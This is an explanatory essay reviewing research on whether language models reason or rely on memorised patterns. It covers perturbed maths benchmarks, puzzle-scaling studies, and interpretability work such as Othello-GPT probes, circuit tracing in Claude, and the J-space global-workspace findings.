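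Some of these problems are unfair. In one, the solver must work out how much more the bread costs than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a sensible reader might assume the donations are supposed to affect the answer. But nobody who understood the kiwi problem would subtract the small kiwis. In that case the models seem to have learned that a number in a word problem is usually meant to be used.

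Newer models handle altered problems better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Irrelevant material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and not in the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models also performed well under most changes of wording and format. The prompts differed from those in the earlier studies, so the scores can't be compared exactly, but the weakness that made GSM-Symbolic famous was not a permanent feature of language models.

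### Common answers are easier

A model trained to predict text should produce common text more accurately than rare text, even when the task has only one right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right for likely outputs and 53% for unlikely ones.

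GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. It could decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, which is common on the internet. When the shift was 12 places, which is over a hundred times rarer, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

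The apocalypse sentence looks like a guess based on very little decoding. But a model that prefers common answers may still be working something out. Suppose its decoding favours "cot" over "cat" by three to one, but "cat" is ten times as common in text. Combining the two gives odds of ten to three for "cat". People do something similar when they read smudged handwriting. GPT-4's decoding was probably unreliable, and it filled the gaps with what people usually write. It also got 13% of the unlikely messages exactly right, which would be very hard to do by guessing.

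*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The model was much better at rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Differences could also show up in how much text it wrote. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens. The model is now two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems.

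### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple made a broader claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They compared models trained to write long reasoning with ordinary versions of the same models, using four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In river crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with limits on who may be left together. The other two puzzles involved swapping two sets of checkers along a row and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

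"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on puzzles of increasing size. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both scored zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The paper suggests that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training.

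*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so the answer roughly doubles in length with each extra disk. The Apple researchers allowed the models about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, a full answer for 13 disks would need about 82,000, so no model could have written it out. But the limit can't explain why the models were already failing at ten disks, where the answer has 1,023 moves and takes about 10,000 tokens.

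Small errors explain more of the drop in accuracy on long puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi in only 36% of attempts, and one that is right 99% of the time will almost never finish. Accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore collapse as the puzzles get longer, even if the model is no worse at each move. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

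The reply was clearly right that the river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to these unsolvable puzzles as failures. The reply also reported that models could write a short program to solve a large Tower of Hanoi. This result is less impressive, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

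Later reruns supported parts of both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) found that models still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. On river crossings that do have solutions, the models succeeded with more than a hundred pairs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), a system completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, by giving each move to a separate model call and using votes among several answers to catch errors. This shows that a surrounding system can stop errors from building up, but not that the model can plan a million moves, since the system had already broken the task into single steps.

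*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern on other tasks that are easy but tedious for people. All the models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek's R1, failed once the tasks were large enough. People also make mistakes in long, boring tasks, so failing at one is poor evidence that a person or model wasn't thinking at the start.

### Tracing answers to the training text

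Instead of changing the question, researchers can look for the training documents that made an answer more likely. Ruis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two models from the company Cohere with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Retraining a model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training. In simplified form, the influence of document $d$ on answer $a$ to question $q$ is

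$$I(d) \approx \nabla \log p(a \mid q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \log p(d).$$

The first term is the direction of change in the model's weights that would make the answer more likely, and the last is the direction in which the document pushes them. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the training error changes in different directions. If the two directions align, the document helped to produce the answer.

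"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked five million training documents by their influence on language models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, and they often contained a formula or code for solving them.

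This is good evidence that the models had learned something more general than a set of answers. But the documents were only a sample of the training data, and the calculation is approximate. It estimates what shaped the weights, but doesn't show what the network does when it gets a question. A model trained on a document that explains how to find a slope could learn the procedure, or a shortcut that works on most school exercises.

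### Problems without known answers

A model can rely less on memory when a problem is new. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. People can solve all of the environments, but the best of the leading models scored about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026.

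In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and send back its moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses for models from different companies, so it is the better figure for comparing them. The higher score comes from a harness with features, designed by OpenAI, that manage what stays in the model's context window during a long game, so it shows what the model can do as part of a larger system. Either score would be very hard to get by recalling solutions, provided the environments were new to the model, but the scores don't show how the model worked out the rules.

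Open problems in mathematics seem to offer an even cleaner test, provided nobody has already solved them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was useful, but it hadn't solved them itself.

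On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one special class of objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is much more reliable than a quick human reading, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

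If even a few of the new results are correct and nobody had proved them before, the model can't have retrieved those proofs from its training data. It might have developed an idea step by step, or combined known techniques in thousands of attempts until one passed the checker. The published proof could look the same in both cases. Records of the failed attempts would help distinguish them, but wouldn't establish whether the steps the model wrote caused its answers.

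The same problem arises with addition. A model that reliably adds eight-digit numbers without a calculator can't be working like Block's machine, because there are about $8 \times 10^{15}$ pairs of such numbers, too many to store. But it might add from right to left and carry, or it might estimate the size of the total and work out the last digit separately. Errors can help distinguish these methods, because a missed carry and a bad estimate produce different wrong answers. But as models get better at a task, they make fewer errors, so their answers provide less evidence of how they do it.

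## Evidence from inside the model: intermediate steps

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, so they don't have to infer its method from its mistakes. But the numbers aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out which of them, if any, represent a carried digit or the subject of a sentence.

### Reading a state and changing it

To find such information, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that takes an internal state and predicts a fact about the text. Suppose the fact is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researchers run thousands of half-finished sentences through the model, save the state just before the verb, and label each one. A simple probe gives every number in the state $x$ a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability:

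$$p(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training the probe adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but does not change the language model. If the probe is then right about new sentence openings, such as "The keys to the cabinet", the state must contain information about the subject.

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A powerful enough probe can also compute something the model didn't. If a state holds only two numbers, the probe can learn to add them and output the sum. Researchers therefore compare their results with those of the same probe on an untrained network.

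According to the theories of representation that Millière and Buckner draw on, a state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only whether the state carries the information. Researchers have to change the state to test whether it influences behaviour.

The simplest change is to switch off some neurons and see what gets worse. This is crude, because one neuron often helps to encode several unrelated things. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run "The capital of France is" through the model and save its internal states. They then run "The capital of Germany is", but replace one component's state with the saved one from the French prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information about the country, and the model used it. The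 hypothesis predicts "Paris" specifically, whereas a damaged network might give any wrong answer.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, because anyone can calculate what the internal states should contain. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, one move can flip discs in several directions at once. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square, although this determines which moves are legal.

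Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each token stood for a square, and the network was not given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorised games, the researchers trained another network without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. When tested on games that did open at C5, this network made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

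The researchers then tried to read the board from the network's internal states. A simple probe got more than 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, or about one square per board, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got 26% wrong.

Next, they edited the board. They chose one disc, flipped it in their own record to get a new board $B'$, and nudged the internal state $x$ until the probe reported $B'$:

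$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output $p(x)$ is from the new board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. They repeated the edit in the later layers, which would otherwise have used unedited information. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board, counting every move it wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 positions, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The result on impossible boards is the most convincing, since the network can't have stored the moves that follow them.

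*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simple probe works well if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Li and colleagues had thought the network encoded the board in a complicated way because their simple probe, which looked for colour, had failed. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with the move number, which a simple probe can't do because it only computes a weighted total. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found very similar board features in all of them, so the features are unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

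In 2024, researchers studied how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board by examining individual neurons, and found rules tied to particular squares. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board with many such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a general procedure.

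### From Dallas to Austin

Othello-GPT is a small network that does one thing, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for intermediate steps in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers built a "replacement model", using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. This model has 30 million "features" in place of the small networks inside Claude's layers, and few of them are active at any time. The researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it. For each prompt, they draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others, then remove the minor features and group the rest by hand.

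One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly continued with "Austin". Claude could have relied on a similar sentence it had stored, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital features together activated features that favour "Austin".

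The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested that hypothesis on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something other than a capital. They ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

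A stored sentence about Dallas can't explain that answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt. But the swap doesn't show how much the Texas step normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values. In a similar experiment with antonyms, the inserted features took effect only at about four times their normal strength. The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so Claude seems to have used a shortcut and the two-step route at once. Each step might also be just an association, which wouldn't satisfy the stricter accounts of inference.

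Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later found the same combination in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The model activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", but it also had shortcuts that bypassed the Texas features.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published some of the successes. Claude may also use intermediate steps on the other prompts, since the method can miss them, but we can't assume that it does. The substitute also reproduces Claude imperfectly, and it copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. In the antonym example, the graph couldn't show a crucial link because it ran through attention.

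### Choosing the rhyme first

Rhyming verse can show whether a model prepares for more than the next token. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

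Attention gives later tokens access to the states stored at the line break, so a word chosen there can affect the whole line. The rabbit features helped produce "like", several words before the rhyme, by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, Claude worded the line differently, in a way that suited "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and inserting "green" at different tokens, but this changed the last word only when done at the line break.

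The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line doesn't rhyme, but Claude wrote a sensible lead-up to "green" instead of producing the word as soon as its feature was active. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. They say their tool may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan.

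Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have used open models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a test of whether a line leads up to its rhyme. The test removes the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then has the model fill in that word again. A model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no first line to rhyme with, so if it still writes "trick", the earlier words in the line must already make that word likely. In the paper's example of steering, Gemma2 9B switches from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme and is likely to change the words before the rhyme as well.

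Other 2026 work found less planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models plan better than smaller ones on other tasks, but that Qwen3 models plan little when writing couplets. The models with 8 billion weights still produced at least a loose rhyme, such as "craze" with "page", more than 70% of the time, so a model can evidently rhyme fairly well without choosing the word in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to look at the line break for information about the coming rhyme. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it found a clear signal only in the largest model of each. This fits the idea that planning appears in larger models, but a probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds.

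The most direct challenge is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which applied Anthropic's type of intervention to open models. When the experimenters inserted a word throughout the writing of a line, it appeared in 1,545 lines, and in 1,540 of them it was the first word. They counted changed rhymes in six ways and found none by any of them. In these models, the intervention only forced out the next token. This doesn't refute the result for Claude, where the inserted word usually came at the end of a line that led up to it. But it shows that getting a model to output an inserted word is not evidence of planning, and that other models may not write verse the way Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

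### Sums by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic neither by a general procedure nor by recalling stored answers. They gave four open models problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced some of each model's internal states with states from other problems, such as 21 + 17, to find which parts of the model affect the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where the later layers build up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%) were enough for the model to get the problems right.

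Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as being even. Several rules together can pick out an answer that no single rule can. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and another those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The range and the last digit leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

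Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule covered, more than on problems it didn't cover. Many answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. When a model got a problem wrong, it usually had enough relevant rules, but they gave the correct answer too little support.

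The model combines rules that each apply to many problems, so it isn't using a lookup table. It also isn't using the method children learn at school, which handles numbers of any length with the same few steps. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the answer is 1,640. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they defined the types of rule themselves and may have imposed human categories on the neurons. Their models also read each number in these problems as a single token, so they never received the separate digits that the school method works on. A model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

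### Orbits without gravitation

Kepler could predict where a planet would go, but Newton explained why with a law that also covers falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for systems it had not seen were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

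They didn't look for the law in the network's internal states. A probe can often find several different descriptions of the world in the same states, and it can't tell which of them the network uses. Instead, they trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should learn this easily. According to the law, the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

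$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the predictions, and got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

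The comparison is a little unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, and the coordinates gave the network very little information about that. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which the coordinates do reveal. The network probably learned the shapes of orbits, which was all its training required, just as Kepler made his predictions without a force law.

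Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each possible board a random label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different games that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one with no earlier training scored 0.708. When they trained a network to report the board itself, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

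These results are compatible with those of the earlier edits. Li and colleagues showed that a network uses information about the board to choose legal moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues showed that this information doesn't readily help with a new task. Their test also involves further training, which changes the weights, so it measures how a network learns and is only indirect evidence about the states the network had before that training.

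### One general method or many narrow ones

The edits to Othello-GPT and Claude are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have nothing between input and output. In both, an internal state held an intermediate result, and changing it changed the output as the researchers had predicted, so these models have an intervening process in the serious sense. The arithmetic rules also count as an intervening process, because switching them off mostly stops the model from solving the problems they apply to.

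But a model can compute a real intermediate result with a patchwork of special-case rules. Othello-GPT's moves depend on an encoded board, and it seems to compute that board with rules for particular squares. The same could be true of the Texas features in Claude. As Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain, a graph of one prompt is an "execution trace". It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. We can't tell from the Dallas graph whether Claude would also identify the state first for a small town in Ohio, or whether it has a separate shortcut for every famous city.

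The tools can also make a process look more piecemeal than it is. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, which would be a single compact method. Researchers who study the same task with a substitute model instead see many separate features for different combinations of numbers. The substitute preserves the information but can "shatter" its geometry. But grouping features by hand can make a process look too tidy.

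Some findings suggest that models can reuse the same parts across different tasks. Claude has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it is active far outside arithmetic problems. In one list of references, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of a journal would date from 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela represents good future moves and relies on them in some positions. Leela is a transformer, though not a language model, so the finding shows that transformers can learn more than rules of thumb about the current position.

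Narrow rules might explain some of the behaviour that first made people suspicious. If GPT-4 did base-10 sums with rules for particular ranges and final digits, it would have few such rules for base 9, where its accuracy fell sharply. These rules wouldn't explain, however, why a few worked examples helped it so much in base 9. To find out what the examples changed, someone would have to repeat these experiments on GPT-4 itself, but OpenAI has not released its weights.

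## Evidence from inside the model: what the model can report

People can describe some of what goes on in their heads, such as a plan for dinner, but not how they keep their balance or recognise a face. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar division inside the company's language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that Claude has a small set of internal states that it can report, hold on request and reason with, alongside far more processing that it can't use in these ways. This is the most direct claim yet that something between a model's input and output works like thought.

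The idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that all the other systems can read. For example, someone who notices a smell of gas can then name it, remember the stove and walk to the kitchen. "Consciously accessible" means only that the information is available for reasoning, action and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

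### How the Jacobian lens works

The researchers wanted to find states that make a model ready to say a word, even if it isn't about to say it. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens. Suppose you slightly change the internal state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final layer's states will then change too, both at that position and at later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each number in the final state changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions and a thousand passages of text:

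$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

To read a particular state, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, $W_U$ gives each token a score, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later. A state may lead to a word in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage, so averaging over many passages keeps only the effects that recur.

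When Claude processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens gives each token its own direction in the space of internal states, so researchers can also use it to swap two concepts. They measure how much of a state lies along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. J-space is their name for the states they can build by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's states. The lens shows little of interest in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token.

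### Reporting, holding and reasoning

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced soccer with rugby, Claude answered "Rugby".

This isn't very surprising, because the lens is designed to find states that affect what the model says. It is more informative to compare these states with the rest of the model's information about a concept. The researchers recorded the state produced by a request to talk about a concept, and split it into a part inside J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 6–7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to make swaps. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

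To test whether Claude can hold a thought on request, researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Claude copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". When they asked it to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Telling models to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling them to think about it, but more often than not mentioning it. The fruit result is weak evidence of deliberate control, because mentioning a concept can bring it into J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The arithmetic result is better evidence, because the prompt contained neither nine nor seven.

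The most important experiments concern silent reasoning. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the prompt about legs, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and randomly chosen replacements. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer (the number). If the "ant" direction just happened to contain a little of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Opus 4.5 also seemed to do longer calculations in order. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

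The lens also adds to the evidence that language models plan rhymes. After a first line ending in "night", Claude planned "fight" and wrote about "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the planned word for "light", Claude wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

### One concept, many uses

A workspace should let many processes use the same information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes four questions about France. When the same swap replaced France with China, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. This would be hard to explain if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question.

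The swap worked less well in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four types of question about each. It produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. It failed most often when the original concept had been only weakly present in J-space, so the model may have been using information that the lens couldn't read.

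The theory also predicts that well-practised tasks can bypass the workspace. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked to name the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

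They found the same division with line lengths, which Claude tracks to predict line breaks. When Claude simply continued a text with fixed-width lines, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't affect where Claude broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude evidently had the count in both cases, but used J-space only when it had to report the number or do something else with it.

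### What Claude loses without J-space

The researchers then suppressed J-space more generally by removing the ten most active directions at each position across a range of layers. They spared any token the model was likely to write next, to avoid simply blocking its answer.

In tests on fourteen tasks, Claude could still judge the sentiment and grammar of a text, answer multiple-choice questions, pick the odd one out and find answers in a passage, even with the heaviest suppression. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding ciphers, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets. Most predictions of ordinary text changed much less than the answers to two-step questions.

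Gurnee and colleagues see this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But in most of the tasks where performance held up, the model only had to choose between given answers or copy from a passage, while in most of those where performance dropped, it had to produce an answer itself. Removing directions that promote words might make producing an answer harder even if those directions play no special role in reasoning. Leaving the directions for the most likely next tokens in place only partly addresses this problem, because the model may need other words later.

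Claude's accuracy on school mathematics problems held up much better when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. This counts against the explanation that Claude had a general difficulty with producing words, which should have made its accuracy worse when it had to write more. The researchers suggest that the model had written down what it would otherwise have held in J-space.

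### What the commentators accept

Anthropic published three invited commentaries with the paper, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The most enthusiastic is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of workspace theory and so have an interest in its success. They call the finding a landmark and accept that J-space makes information widely available for reasoning. Dehaene acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft.

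They found one important feature missing from the early version of the paper. In the brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden switch in which one interpretation wins. The researchers later tested for ignition in the model by blending the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's state changed gradually with the blend. From about a third of the way through the layers, it settled near one country or the other.

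Another concern was that about 25 directions can be active at once, whereas people can usually hold only three or four things in working memory. But many of the directions represent parts of the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that loops between brain areas keep a thought active, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers only once. They suggest that the succession of layers, and the text the model writes and reads back, may partly make up for the lack of loops.

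Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious. They see strong evidence that some of the model's states have special uses, but are not fully convinced that these states form a single system. The states useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might work differently, and the lens would find both just because both affect later words. They also note that in the theory, a workspace connects separate specialised systems, and that the paper doesn't show that Claude has such systems.

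### Does the lens favour the result?

The lens selects directions for their effect on later words, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the model too. Butlin and colleagues raise this point about the paper's evidence for broadcasting. For example, later layers amplify these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but that difference may partly reflect how the researchers chose the directions. The same worry applies to the finding that the J-space part of a concept has more effect on reports than the rest.

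It applies much less to the reasoning experiments. The "ant" direction is the one that tends to make the model say "ant", but the way the lens works doesn't guarantee that inserting this direction will make the model say "6". The model gives that answer only if the rest of the network uses the concept as it would if the model had worked out for itself that the animal was an ant.

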